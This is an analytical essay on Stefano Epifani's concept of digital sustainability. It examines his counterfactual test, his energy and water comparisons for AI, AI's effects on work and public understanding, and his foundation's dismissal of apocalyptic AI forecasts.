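# Stefano Epifani on the social and environmental effects of artificial intelligence

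## Who Stefano Epifani is and what "digital sustainability" means

Stefano Epifani is an Italian academic and commentator, and president of the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale (Foundation for Digital Sustainability), a research foundation in Rome. He studies how digital technology relates to sustainable development, which meets people's present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. His central claim is that no technology is sustainable or unsustainable in itself. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), this means that one can conclude little from the amount of energy and water AI uses without also asking what would have happened if it had not been used.

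### Career and foundation

Epifani began teaching Internet Studies at Sapienza University of Rome in 2003 and working with United Nations agencies on sustainable urban development in 2010. Epifani founded the online magazine Tech Economy, now Tech Economy 2030, in 2012 and the Digital Transformation Institute in 2015. These dates come from the release in which the Digital Transformation Institute (2021) announced that it had become a legally recognised research foundation. Since then it has used two names, both part of its legal name (Digital Transformation Institute ETS – Fondazione di Ricerca per la Sostenibilità Digitale), so "the institute" and "the foundation" are the same body.

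The foundation's theme is also the title of Epifani's book, *Sostenibilità digitale*, whose subtitle translates as "why sustainability cannot do without digital transformation". The book covers how digital technology affects Agenda 2030, the United Nations programme of 2015 with its 17 Sustainable Development Goals, and which public policies would help. Enrico Giovannini, Italy's infrastructure minister at the time of the 2021 release, wrote a preface. The book sold more than four thousand copies within a few months.

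Epifani was still president of the foundation in July 2026, according to a wire story, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. In 2023 Epifani taught digital sustainability at the University of Pavia. The staff page, University of Bologna's *Stefano Epifani*, now lists Epifani as an adjunct professor in computer science and engineering, with no teaching in 2025/26. The syllabus, University of Bologna's *Sostenibilita' digitale*, lists Epifani for one of three modules in a 2026/27 course on the Cesena campus. Epifani also writes columns for the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore.

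Universities, public institutions and companies make up the foundation. The 2021 release has the fullest list of members and partners:

- energy companies: Enel and Eni
- technology and IT companies: Cisco Italia, ACI Informatica, EHT and Gruppo Fincons
- others: the certification company DNV, the water utility Gruppo CAP, the pollster Ipsos, the traders' association Confcommercio, The Smart City Association Italy and two smaller firms
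- six departments or laboratories at five universities (Sapienza, Ca' Foscari in Venice, Pavia, Cagliari and Palermo)

The supporting members appoint delegates to the foundation's scientific and steering committees, which also include representatives of universities, associations and public institutions. In 2021 the delegates included managers from Enel and Eni.

The network has grown to include the IT group Almaviva, which joined in 2023, and the cybersecurity company Gyala. It had 19 universities when Gyala (2025) announced its entry. In that announcement, Epifani said that partners take part in research, get priority access to data and results, and may sponsor conferences and seminars. Enel was also the main partner in a project to define metrics for the impact of digital projects, alongside Cisco Italia, DNV and Italgas, according to Smart Green Post's *Digital transformation and sustainability*.

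The foundation has a three-year agreement with AgID, the Italian state's digital agency, that involves no money. Under the *Protocollo d'intesa tra l'Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale e la Digital Transformation Institute*, which both sides signed in March 2025, AgID endorses the foundation's Manifesto and the two share research and good practice.

Some members sell digital systems, and others sell the electricity that runs them. Readers of Epifani's work on AI's footprint should know this, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and the argument is simple enough to check directly.

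### What the term covers

Epifani sets out the concept in a short essay, "Sostenibilità digitale: attenzione alle semplificazioni!" ("Digital sustainability: beware of simplifications!"), in *Dall'IA alla Blockchain* (2024), an issue of the magazine of ENEA, Italy's national agency for energy and new technologies. Epifani defines digital sustainability as the systemic role of digital technology with respect to sustainability. Technology is both a tool for pursuing the goals of sustainable development and itself something to steer by sustainability criteria. The term therefore covers the complex and systemic interactions of digitisation and digital transformation with environmental, economic and social sustainability.

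The same definition, without the words "complex and systemic", appeared before the essay in the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale's *Digital Sustainability Paper* (2023), and Epifani was one of its signatories. The paper is a set of policy proposals with more than seventy named contributors from ministry agencies, utilities, banks, universities and technology companies.

Epifani separates this from the sustainability *of* digital technology, which is narrower. In Italian the two differ by one small word: *sostenibilità digitale* against *sostenibilità del digitale*. The narrower term takes in the costs that technology itself imposes over its life:

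- Production: mining for raw materials destroys habitats, uses water and energy, and often depends on people working in degrading conditions.
- Use: devices and data centres draw electricity, much of it still from non-renewable sources, and planned obsolescence keeps people buying new devices.
- Disposal: electronic waste releases toxic substances where recycling is poor.

Epifani complains that journalists treat this part as the whole. Often they do the same with an even smaller part, energy use, because it is the easiest to calculate.

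The complaint has some merit, but the narrow usage also appears outside journalism. Epifani co-teaches a University of Bologna course called "digital sustainability", and its syllabus is mostly about energy-efficient software, the carbon footprint of applications, small AI models and electronic waste. It also introduces the social and economic dimensions and the ethics of AI, but a student could still finish the course with roughly the meaning that Epifani blames on the press.

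The other component is sustainability *thanks to* digital technology, meaning the environmental, economic and social gains from using it. Epifani proposes asking of any technology, "how would it have gone without it?" In the essay, he applies this counterfactual test to an email, which replaces a posted letter, and to an AI system that manages a large building's air conditioning. Digital sustainability in the full sense includes both the costs and the gains, and how they affect each other.

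### Why no technology is sustainable in itself

The essay's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every human action, every living thing and every technology has some effect on the environment, the economy and society. Having an effect can't be what makes a technology unsustainable, or everything would be.
2. How large the effects are, and whether they do good or harm, depends on where people adopt a technology, how they use it, and what follows directly and indirectly. An email that replaces a letter saves emissions. A pointless email just adds them.
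3. Technology, environment, economy and society change one another. Epifani thinks it a mistake to see technology as a mere tool, since it redefines the systems it enters. An effect in one of them can therefore turn up as a gain or a loss in another.
4. So "sustainable" and "unsustainable" describe a technology in a particular use and setting, and nobody can attach them to the technology alone.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps alone. The third matters more for what comes afterwards, because it means that anyone judging even one particular use must consider more than the environment.

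The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a technology could still do harm in nearly every use people actually make of it. Some harms also come from a product's design, however it is used. A phone designed to become obsolete does that harm in a hospital as much as in a teenager's pocket. Epifani accepts part of this, writing that the argument does not make digital technology always sustainable. The argument does rule out concluding that AI is unsustainable just because it uses a lot of electricity, or that it is green just because it can optimise a power grid.

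The institute combines this neutral view of technology with a more favourable one. In December 2019 it presented its general ten-point Manifesto for Digital Sustainability (TechEconomy2030's *Manifesto per la Sostenibilità Digitale*) at the Chamber of Deputies. According to the fourth point, people direct technology, and technology in turn acts on people, the economy and the environment. According to the fifth, technology is neither good nor bad but has effects in both directions, and the task is to minimise the bad ones and make the most of the good ones. But according to the tenth, history shows technology improving people's lives, and decision-makers should favour the greatest possible technological development, steered towards a sustainable world without slowing progress. That doesn't follow from neutrality, because someone could agree that every technology needs judging use by use and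 still want to slow some of them down until the judging is done. The tenth point, like the subtitle of Epifani's book, depends on a separate claim about the historical record.

### Three hard cases

In the ENEA essay Epifani raises three cases in which the effects pull against each other, and leaves all three as questions.

The first is a self-driving system that has a heavy environmental impact but reduces accidents, and so road deaths. Using the counterfactual test, an assessor can estimate emissions and deaths with and without the system, but the test doesn't show how to compare the difference in tonnes of carbon dioxide with the difference in lives.

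An AI algorithm that uses a great deal of energy but allows the early diagnosis of a tumour looks easier to judge, because most people would accept the energy use. The judgement still depends heavily on what the assessor compares the algorithm with. It is clearly worthwhile if the alternative is no early diagnosis, but wasteful if a smaller model could find the same tumours with a tenth of the energy. Asking "how would it have gone without it?" doesn't by itself lead an assessor to look for the smaller model.

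In the third case, the environment gains and people lose because a system cuts emissions but reduces its users' privacy. Privacy raises a difficulty that energy doesn't, because many people regard it as a right, and a right normally limits what anyone may do, whatever the benefits. Epifani's own material doesn't settle whether to treat privacy as such a limit or to weigh its loss against the benefits. His slides for a parliamentary inquiry, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Epifani, 2023), list twelve characteristics of sustainable AI for small Italian firms. The list includes both privacy and energy efficiency, but it doesn't rank them or give a rule for cases where they conflict.

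All three cases support the claim that a technology's label depends on more than its footprint. They also show that knowing the context isn't enough to reach a verdict. In the privacy case, for example, an assessor could know everything about the setting and still not know what to conclude.

### The problem of weights

Epifani's general answer is that sustainability is "a function of inter-systemic balancing". The main objection is that balancing needs a common unit, or at least a set of weights, and Epifani supplies neither. Taking the word "function" literally makes the gap easy to see. Let E, S and C be scores for a system's effects on the environment, society and the economy. The overall value is then

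V = (wE × E) + (wS × S) + (wC × C)

where each w is the weight an assessor gives to that dimension. Suppose two assessors agree that the self-driving system scores −3 for the environment, +2 for society and 0 for the economy (the numbers are invented). One of them weights the three equally and gets −1, so the system is unsustainable. The other counts society double and gets +1, so it is sustainable. They don't disagree about any fact. And they have already skipped a harder step, which was to turn tonnes and deaths into scores on the same scale.

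Real assessors do differ this much. In slides from March 2021, Epifani showed a table of four criteria of sustainability, ranging from technology-centred to ecology-centred. The table goes back to the environmental economists Turner and Pearce.

| Criterion | Attitude to resources | Kind of economy |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Exploitation | Free market without constraints |
| Weak | Management and conservation | Green, guided by economic instruments |
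| Strong | Safeguarding | Regulated to keep a steady state |
| Very strong | Extreme preservation | Tightly constrained to cut impact |

An assessor in the top row would probably approve the self-driving system without much thought, while one in the bottom row might reject it no matter how many accidents it prevented.

The same slides come close to setting an order of priority. They list three questions in sequence: what society do we want, what economic model can support it, and how should we pursue it in relation to the environment? This order seems to put society first and the environment last, but it is only a slide, and it doesn't specify how much environmental damage a better society would justify. The Manifesto's eighth point makes the United Nations criteria in Agenda 2030 the guide for technological choices, but these don't settle the question either, because there are 17 goals and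 no rule for how much of one to give up for another.

In *Sovranità digitale*, a column for Il Sole 24 Ore, Epifani (2026) argued that the algorithms behind credit scores and insurance risk contain metrics and decision rules, and that whoever governs those metrics in effect governs where resources go. A sustainability score is the same kind of formula, so whoever chooses its weights largely determines the result.

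The essay's answer to the difficulty is full life-cycle analysis, which follows a product from the mine through manufacture and use to disposal and adds up its effects at each stage. Epifani writes that without well-structured models of this sort, it is particularly hard to judge a technology's impact. Two assessors who use the same model can't reach different verdicts merely because one of them forgot the mining or the electronic waste. But the analysis produces an inventory of quantities, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide and litres of water. Ordinary versions don't measure loss of privacy, and assessors who use versions that include social effects still have to decide how much weight to give those effects against the rest. They would get further if they published their weights and checked whether changing them changes the verdict.

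In Epifani's defence, critics who look only at energy also assign weights. They give every other effect a weight of zero, usually without noticing. Different kinds of effects don't have to be weighed against each other when a system's negative and positive effects are measured in the same unit, such as the electricity an AI system uses and the electricity it saves in a building. Those cases depend on whether the numbers are right.

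## Does AI save more energy and water than it uses?

To apply Epifani's counterfactual test, an assessor estimates emissions or water use with and without the technology, counting what the technology itself consumes, and calculates the difference. Meters can record what happens with the technology, but the estimate for the world without it is always a guess about what people would have done instead.

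Epifani has put numbers on three examples: an email, the air conditioning of a large building, and the world's leaking water pipes.

### An email against a letter

In the ENEA essay, Epifani puts the emissions from an email with a one-megabyte attachment at 10 to 20 grams of CO2, and those from a letter at more than 100 grams, counting printing, the envelope, delivery and disposal. He gives no source for either figure. If both are right, replacing a letter with such an email cuts emissions by at least 80%.

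But few emails replace letters. Newsletters, notifications and one-line replies fill most inboxes, and nobody would have posted them. At 10 to 20 grams each, 100 emails emit 1,000 to 2,000 grams, about as much as 10 to 20 letters. If the other emails replace nothing, email breaks even when between one in ten and one in five replaces a letter, or slightly fewer, since a letter emits "over" 100 grams.

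Epifani's exception for pointless emails is too narrow, because even a very useful quick reply can add emissions if nobody would have sent it by post.

This calculation leaves out some points in email's favour. A short message without an attachment presumably emits much less than 10 grams, and some emails replace a car journey, which emits far more than a letter. It's also unclear what a figure per email means, since servers and networks draw nearly the same power whether or not one more message passes through them.

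### Air conditioning in a large building

The second example is an AI system that manages the air conditioning of a hospital, factory or university. Epifani writes, again without citing a source, that empirical data show a saving of around 10% of emissions, and he concludes that the AI's own footprint is "probabilmente trascurabile" (probably negligible). He does not calculate that footprint in the essay, but a rough estimate is easy to make.

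If a hospital used 5 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year for heating and cooling (an invented figure), a 10% saving would be 500,000 kWh. A controller that adjusts the system every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. According to Ciacci (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale di Google smentisce gli ecologisti*, Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text query to its assistant Gemini, while earlier estimates ranged from 0.3 to 7. If each decision used as much energy as a chatbot query, the controller would use 25 kWh a year by Google's figure, or about 740 kWh by the highest earlier estimate. A dedicated server drawing 500 watts day and night would use about 4,400 kWh a year, still under 1% of the saving.

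So Epifani's guess looks right for a large building, but it would be wrong for a small flat that uses 2,000 kWh a year for cooling, where the same server would use over twenty times the energy it saved.

The 10% is plausible too. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues at Google and DeepMind report that an AI controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. That is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own system.

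Epifani adds that heating and cooling can cause 30% to 50% of a city's emissions. If every heating and cooling system in the city saved 10%, the city would emit 3% to 5% less, but savings in large buildings alone would achieve only part of that reduction.

Neither sum includes making and disposing of the equipment, although Epifani wants assessments to cover the full life cycle. This omission matters more for AI than for most building equipment because servers are replaced sooner. Ala, da Empoli and colleagues (2025) write in *Dare Energ-IA all'Italia*, a report from the Italian think tank I-Com, that data centres replace 42% of their servers every two to three years.

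### The world's electricity

A good result in one hospital doesn't show that AI as a whole saves more than it uses. Epifani puts all digital technology at 2% to 4% of global emissions and expects that share to double in the coming years. He asks whether that is a little or a lot and answers, "It depends." The news site Il Sussidiario gives almost the same range, 2.5% to 3.7%, for AI alone.

That can't have been right in 2024, and it is a clear example of the sloppy coverage Epifani complains about. Ala and colleagues report that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity that year, and they cite an estimate that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of data-centre electricity in the United States. If the same share held worldwide, AI used at most 0.3% of the world's electricity.

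AI's share is growing, though. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Enlit World's "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (April 2026). The IEA expects them to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026). Such forecasts can be wrong. In September 2024 Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, cited 1,000 TWh for 2026, in remarks that the ENEA magazine printed a few pages before Epifani's essay. His figure included crypto-assets, so the two aren't directly comparable, but consumption now seems likely to reach that level some years later than he said.

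The possible savings are larger than the consumption. Ala and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They also put the potential saving in industry at about 8 exajoules (roughly 2,200 TWh). Data centres using 1,000 TWh would emit 0.45 billion tonnes of CO2 at about 0.45 kilograms per kWh, roughly the current world average. On these numbers, AI could save about three times what all data centres emit, including those not used for AI.

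The IEA's estimate of what AI could save assumes widespread adoption, but data centres are being built whether or not factories and grid operators adopt it. Location also matters, because electricity saved by a factory in one country does not relieve an overloaded grid in another. *Intelligenza artificiale e domanda di energia*, a paper on the geography of AI's energy demand, stresses that data centres depend on energy sources concentrated in particular places.

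Google's figure per query doesn't settle the matter either, because ordinary text queries account for very little of the electricity data centres use. At 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion queries a day use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.02% of what data centres used in 2025. More of the total must come from training, video, long chains of reasoning and software agents that call a model thousands of times, along with everything data centres do besides AI. Sending fewer text queries therefore saves very little. Euronews' *Consumi energetici di IA e data center pari a molti Paesi* (2026) paired a United Nations report on data centres that consume as much as whole countries with advice to be less polite to AI, but dropping one "thank you" a day would save less than 0.1 kWh a year.

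### Rebound effects

Efficiency can also raise total use, because it makes the activity cheaper and people do more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect. If S is the saving that engineers expect and r is the fraction that extra use eats up, then

actual saving = S × (1 − r)

Suppose the hospital saves 500,000 kWh and its managers use 150,000 kWh to cool wards they previously left warm. Then r is 0.3 and the actual saving is 350,000 kWh. If r is greater than 1, the efficiency gain has increased total consumption.

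Ala and colleagues warn that savings from AI could lead to enough extra consumption to cancel the benefit, and they call for regulation to prevent it. Epifani's test can account for this effect, provided the assessor compares total use on both sides. The email example shows that the effect is easy to miss when comparing a single message with a single letter.

Data centres would probably use more electricity in 2030 even if chips stopped improving, so the doubling isn't all rebound from cheaper computing. Some rebound is also worth having on Epifani's broad view of sustainability, since the patients in the newly cooled wards are better off.

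### The water sum

Epifani's most ambitious use of the test is a column for World Water Day in Il Sole 24 Ore. The calculation by Epifani, in *Information terrorism on AI and the water we actually waste*, goes like this:

- By 2027 AI could consume 0.3 to 0.6 billion cubic metres of water a year, for cooling servers and generating their electricity. It would withdraw about 6.6 billion and return most of it.
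- Each year 126 billion cubic metres enter the world's water networks and never reach a customer's bill. This is non-revenue water: leaks, illegal connections, and metering and billing errors.
- Suppose utilities apply AI, sensors and other digital technology to 10% of networks and save 10% there. They recover 126 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.26 billion cubic metres.
- That is more than twice what AI consumes.

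The AI figures closely match those in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), where Li, Yang and colleagues projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and evaporate 0.38 to 0.60 billion. They also look sensible because European data-centre operators have pledged to use no more than 0.4 litres per kWh, and at that rate 1,000 TWh would take about 0.4 billion cubic metres on site. The 126 billion figure matches Liemberger and Wyatt's estimate in *Quantifying the global non-revenue water problem* (2019), though they valued the loss at $39 billion a year and Epifani puts it at almost 50 billion.

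Epifani writes that Italy's aqueducts waste 3.5 billion cubic metres of water a year, almost half of what enters them and almost six times AI's worldwide consumption. "Almost six times" is correct, but "almost half" is generous rounding, since Istat's *Giornata mondiale dell'acqua* (2024) gives 42.4% for 2022. The volume is consistent with the 8.87 billion cubic metres that Italy withdrew for drinking water in 2024, according to Istat's *Le statistiche sull'acqua* (2026).

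Epifani writes that AI and connected sensors cut visible leaks in Sheffield by almost half, and that machine learning saved 17% to 35% of water in Monterrey, Mexico. He gives no dates, sources or baselines, which makes these cases harder to use as evidence. Visible leaks are only the ones that reach the surface, so halving them doesn't necessarily halve the water lost. Epifani also mentions that the best European utilities lose less than 15% to 20% of their water and the world's best under 5%, but new pipes and careful pressure control can achieve these rates without AI. The column gives no results for the two Italian utilities, Gruppo CAP and MM.

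### What counts as saved water

The calculation compares AI's water "consumption", meaning water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, with non-revenue water, which includes water that people drank without paying for it. Charging for that water saves none of it unless people then use less. Even water that leaks from pipes mostly soaks into the ground or runs into drains. In the English version of the column, Epifani says networks let more than two hundred litres "evaporate" for every litre that AI evaporates, but most of that water doesn't evaporate.

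The table repeats the calculation on other bases, using two illustrative assumptions: that a third of non-revenue water is theft and error, and that a quarter of leaked water is truly lost.

| What the sum compares | Recovered (billion m³ a year) | AI in 2027 (billion m³ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All non-revenue water with AI's consumption (Epifani's version) | 1.26 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Leaks with AI's consumption | 0.84 | 0.3–0.6 |
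| Leaks with AI's withdrawal | 0.84 | 4.2–6.6 |
| Leaked water truly lost with AI's consumption | 0.21 | 0.3–0.6 |

Epifani calls the balance "unequivocal", but it is positive in some rows and negative in others. The second row suits a utility that can't fill its customers' taps, because it loses every litre that leaks, wherever the water ends up. Someone managing a whole river basin would use the last row, since a leak that refills an aquifer isn't a loss to the basin. Epifani also leaves out the electricity and chemicals that a utility saves by mending leaks, which it had been using on water nobody received.

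Global totals hide local water shortages. Water that evaporates from a data centre doesn't soon become usable again nearby, which strains local reserves during heatwaves, as the technology site TecnoAndroid points out. During Uruguay's worst drought for 70 years, Google proposed a data centre in Canelones that would use 7.6 million litres a day, enough for 55,000 people, according to EcoPolitic's *A bottle of water for one ChatGPT response*. That is about 0.002% of the world's non-revenue water, but repairing a pipe in Sheffield wouldn't have replaced any of the water used in Canelones.

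Lombardy would be a fairer place to compare what AI saves with what it uses. *L'Italia non ha ancora una strategia sui data center* (Bonato, 2026) reports that Italy's data centres cluster there and are raising concern about energy, water and land. CAP and MM both run water networks in and around Milan, so the leaks and the servers are close together and someone could work out a local balance. For now, Ala and colleagues think the concentration of data centres in the north limits the risk of water stress, though they want constant monitoring.

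A more basic problem is that "AI" means different things on the two sides of the comparison. Most of the projected water use comes from large data centres that train and run general models. Leak detection needs sensors, a fairly small model and a repair crew. Utilities could have leak detectors without chatbots, so by Epifani's own test the water they save doesn't count in favour of chatbots. The same is true of much of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes. Leak detection on its own looks even better than Epifani suggests, since its footprint must be a tiny part of half a billion cubic metres. The essay's main lesson is to judge a technology use by use, but the column lumps all the uses together.

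### "Consumption is certain, saving is an option"

That line is from the column, and Epifani deserves credit for it. Epifani concedes that AI's water will evaporate whatever happens, while the savings require investment, industrial policy and better management. (Strictly, the consumption is a projection too.)

The gap is large in Italy, where only 79% of the water network is digitally mapped and utilities have divided very little of it into the metered districts that help locate leaks, Ala and colleagues report. They also quote leak-detection accuracies of 97% to 99.79%, but detecting a leak saves no water until someone repairs it. Italy has set aside about €8 billion for water works, but the research firm REF Ricerche found that only 2% of the projects were finished, according to Prima Pagina News' *Ambiente* (2025).

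If the savings in Epifani's scenario have only a 50% chance of happening, the expected recovery falls from 1.26 to 0.63 billion cubic metres, about the same as the highest estimate of AI's consumption in 2027. That consumption will probably keep changing after 2027. If it doubled from the highest estimate by 2030, it would reach 1.2 billion cubic metres, and utilities would need to recover nearly all of the 1.26 billion to offset it.

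There is still good reason to mend pipes, with or without AI. Epifani insists that cutting AI's water use and using AI to cut waste are parts of the same effort. That holds for every row of the table, whether or not AI already saves more water than it uses.

### The charge of "information terrorism"

Epifani defines "information terrorism" (the wording of the newspaper's automatic English translation) as systematically selecting data to suit the story one wants to tell, and uses the phrase to criticize coverage that considers only what AI consumes. Epifani calls it intellectual laziness posing as concern for the environment to ask about AI's impact without asking about the impact of its absence. Epifani makes a similar complaint about companies and experts who use fear to position themselves in another column for the newspaper, *Artificial intelligence, watch out for the good guys*.

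Some coverage does fit the description. Watching America's *Artificial Intelligence Drinks Too Much Water* (2024) reproduces an Italian front-page article according to which AI searches will "burn" half of Britain's water by 2027. Li, Yang and colleagues had made the comparison with Britain for water withdrawn, most of which goes back. The amount that AI would evaporate is about a tenth of that. The article also has ChatGPT using half a litre for every 10 to 50 searches, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, where Google later reported about five drops. (Google counted only the water its data centres use, and the older estimate included power stations, so part of the gap is a difference in scope.)

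Other examples are merely one-sided. *Data center & big tech, emissioni e consumi elettrici fuori scala* (Aliperto, 2026) leads with new Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta sites that will have the carbon footprint of 24 million cars. Readers can't tell from that what the sites will be used for. But "terrorism" is a silly word for this kind of reporting, because a reporter who states emissions correctly hasn't misled anyone about them, and residents and grid operators need the figure whatever the benefits turn out to be.

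By the same definition, Epifani selects data too. He compares the smallest available measure of AI's water use with the largest measure of waste, omits local scarcity, and cites only successes. Both Italian utilities he praises have ties to his foundation. CAP is on its list of members and partners, and MM's Marzio Bonelli coordinated its AI paper, according to Epifani's slides for the 2023 parliamentary inquiry. The column identifies him as the foundation's president but mentions neither tie. Still, he includes the gross withdrawal figure of 6.6 billion cubic metres, the one figure a sceptical reader needs to redo the comparison and reach the opposite conclusion.

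## Work, public understanding and the dismissal of catastrophe

Energy and water use are the easier part of Epifani's balance to assess, because they are measurable. The social part includes AI's effect on jobs, how well people understand AI, and whether it could cause harm on a very large scale.

### How work changes

Well before ChatGPT, Epifani (2018) wrote about work in *1 Maggio*, an article for Labour Day. He recalled that Italy's constitution founds the republic on work, and argued that the concept has changed radically since the drafters debated the wording. In the title, he called for redefining the "sense" of work. On this view, digital transformation changes which activities make sense, as well as how people do them.

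In factory maintenance, for example, a technician inspects every machine once a month because nobody knows which will fail next. Replacing the technician's clipboard with a tablet changes how the inspection is done. If sensors and a model can predict failures, the monthly inspection is no longer needed, and the technician's job becomes deciding whether to believe the model's warnings.

The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale applied the idea to AI in its 2023 submission to the Chamber of Deputies, *Audizione nell'ambito dell'indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, which contains a manifesto and a longer position paper. According to the position paper, AI can call into question whether current work processes make sense. Trials of the technology reveal new uses, which force organisations to redesign their processes, and the new processes require new skills. People will have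 to spot opportunities, manage risks, propose changes to processes, and check and refine what the algorithms produce.

The sequence leaves out the less attractive possibility that a firm uses AI to speed up and monitor the work its staff already do, which requires no new skills. The paper's own list of applications also includes banking algorithms that "support and/or replace" the people who process loan applications.

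The manifesto states that AI will "inevitably" bring negative externalities (harms to people who didn't make the decision) and calls on public institutions to support the organisations, professionals and workers affected. It doesn't specify what the support should consist of or who should pay for it. The word "inevitably" appears to conflict with Epifani's view that a technology's effects depend on its use. The two are compatible if the manifesto's claim is only that, with so many firms adopting AI, some are bound to use it in ways that put people out of work.

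Retraining has barely started in many small Italian firms. Isola (2026) reports in *L'AI entra nelle PMI, ma non ancora nella loro organizzazione* that 46% of firms surveyed spent nothing on training and 69% had invested less than €5,000 in twelve months.

### Jobs lost and jobs "at risk"

Studies of actual employment differ on how much AI has changed it so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones. The records don't establish that AI caused the fall, since firms may have employed fewer young programmers for other reasons.

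Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched surveys of Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours.

Italpress' *Con l'intelligenza artificiale a rischio un posto di lavoro su quattro* (2026) puts one job in four at risk from AI. This is an estimate of what could happen, so it would be a mistake to add it to the number of jobs already lost.

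If AI leads firms to hire fewer beginners, the manifesto's remedy needs to be broader, because a programme for workers who lose their jobs would not cover people who were never hired.

### Awareness, competence and behaviour

In the slides for the parliamentary inquiry, Epifani gives three "dimensions of the problem": awareness, competence and behaviour. The slides don't define them, but he seems to mean that people need to know what AI can do and what its risks are, be able to use it and judge its results, and then act on what they know. The distinction is useful because someone can have one without the others, as the foundation's surveys suggest.

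Its 2024 survey on disinformation, which ENEA's magazine printed beside Epifani's essay, covers all three:

- Awareness: 73% of Italians saw deepfakes (fake videos made with AI) as a risk to democracy, and 76% called fake news a serious threat to society.
- Competence: 40% thought themselves barely able or unable to recognise a deepfake, and 50% thought this of people in general.
- Behaviour: 24% rarely or never checked information they found online. In large cities 36% checked constantly, against 17% in small towns.

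The magazine calls the sample representative but doesn't give its size. Its summary also mentions findings on urban mobility, which seem to come from another survey. The competence figures only show how people rate themselves and one another. To measure competence, researchers would have to show people real and fake videos and count how many they misjudge.

In the foundation's 2023 survey, again reported without a sample size, 71% of entrepreneurs expected AI to have a strong effect on small and medium-sized Italian firms, but only 38% expected one on their own firm. Many of them may have been complacent, or they may have known their own business well and relied on newspapers for their view of other firms.

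The 2026 survey covered owners of micro-enterprises, which Epifani says make up 94.5% of Italian businesses. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that 72% called themselves at least fairly competent with digital technology and 56% worked at a computer for at least four hours a day. Yet 54% didn't use AI, and 63.5% expected no significant effect on their business within three to five years. A similar share, 62%, expected no strong effect on their own firm in 2023, though the two surveys asked different people different questions. La Repubblica's *Microimprese, il 47% non usa l'Intelligenza artificiale* reports that 47% don't use AI because they don't know what it's for. Epifani wants incentives for these firms to be simple, widespread and built on concrete cases.

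Other surveys also find limited use, but their figures differ widely. The foundation's figure implies that up to 46% of micro-enterprises use AI. A Bank of Italy study found 5% among small firms, according to Huffington Post's *Microimprese, cresce (poco) la cultura finanziaria. Ma l'AI resta un vero mistero*. *L'Italia crede nell'intelligenza artificiale, ma non la usa* (Magistroni, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for Meta in which 68% of micro, small and medium-sized firms saw advantages in AI and 25% used it daily. The surveys cover different sizes of firm, and an owner who sometimes asks a chatbot to draft an email may count as a user in one and not in another.

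None of them shows that the non-users are making a mistake. Epifani's own test would require working out what a barber or a two-person workshop would gain from AI compared with carrying on as before.

### Environmentalists and technology

Epifani sees a related failure of understanding among environmentalists. In 2022 the foundation reported that 30% of Italians who put climate change and pollution first used smart mobility services, compared with 42% of those who didn't care about these problems. When Severgnini (2022), in *L'ambientalismo è (ancora) un po' troppo tecno-diffidente*, asked whether Italian environmentalism had a technophobic streak, Epifani said the data showed that it did and that the distrust appeared at every age. He warned that unless environmentalism and technology were reconciled, people would give up a possible advantage for a certain disadvantage. He added that a circular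 economy, in which materials go back into use instead of becoming waste, can't be managed without digital platforms.

But the figures don't include people's reasons for using a service or not using it. Annalisa Spalazzi, an environmentalist whom Severgnini interviewed, lived in a village in the Apennines that had no smart mobility. Fabio Mazza, a student and Extinction Rebellion activist, said that his friends rented student flats and saw no reason to buy a smart thermostat when they could use less heating. Some people who care about the climate presumably cycle instead. A shared-car trip that replaces a bus ride adds emissions, so using smart mobility less may even be greener.

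Some environmentalists nevertheless distrust technology. Mazza knew a few activists, nearly all over 40, who rejected anything except a more natural way of life. Ermete Realacci, honorary president of the environmental group Legambiente, agreed that some environmentalists are technophobes, but thought the bigger problem was a habit of blocking projects instead of building things.

People can also see a technology's harms without distrusting it. In Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale's *Assegnati i premi "Digital Sustainability Award" alle migliori tesi sulla sostenibilità digitale* (2024), Epifani recalled a survey from two years earlier in which 80% of Italians aged 18 to 24 saw technology as a great opportunity. In the same survey, 55% of them also saw it as a source of inequality, job losses and injustice.

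### The case against apocalyptic forecasts

The 2023 position paper is much less patient with people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Its argument has three parts:

1. Current AI, including generative AI, can't invent anything new. It is a powerful "statistical correlator" of existing knowledge.
2. Apocalyptic futures have no scientific basis.
3. Imagining them takes effort away from real problems, such as biased or unreliable results, lost privacy and the power of the platforms that develop AI. These risks, the paper maintains, are no less serious.

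The foundation's working group wrote this, and Epifani, the foundation's president, took the results to parliament. He has since repeated its description of AI under his own name. His book *Il teatro delle macchine pensanti* ("The theatre of thinking machines") argues against ten myths about AI. According to De Laurentiis's review, *The theatre of thinking machines*, the book describes AI models as purely statistical predictors without intelligence or intentions, and opposes both utopian and catastrophist stories. Epifani writes that AI is a "sophisticated amplifier" of the data it receives.

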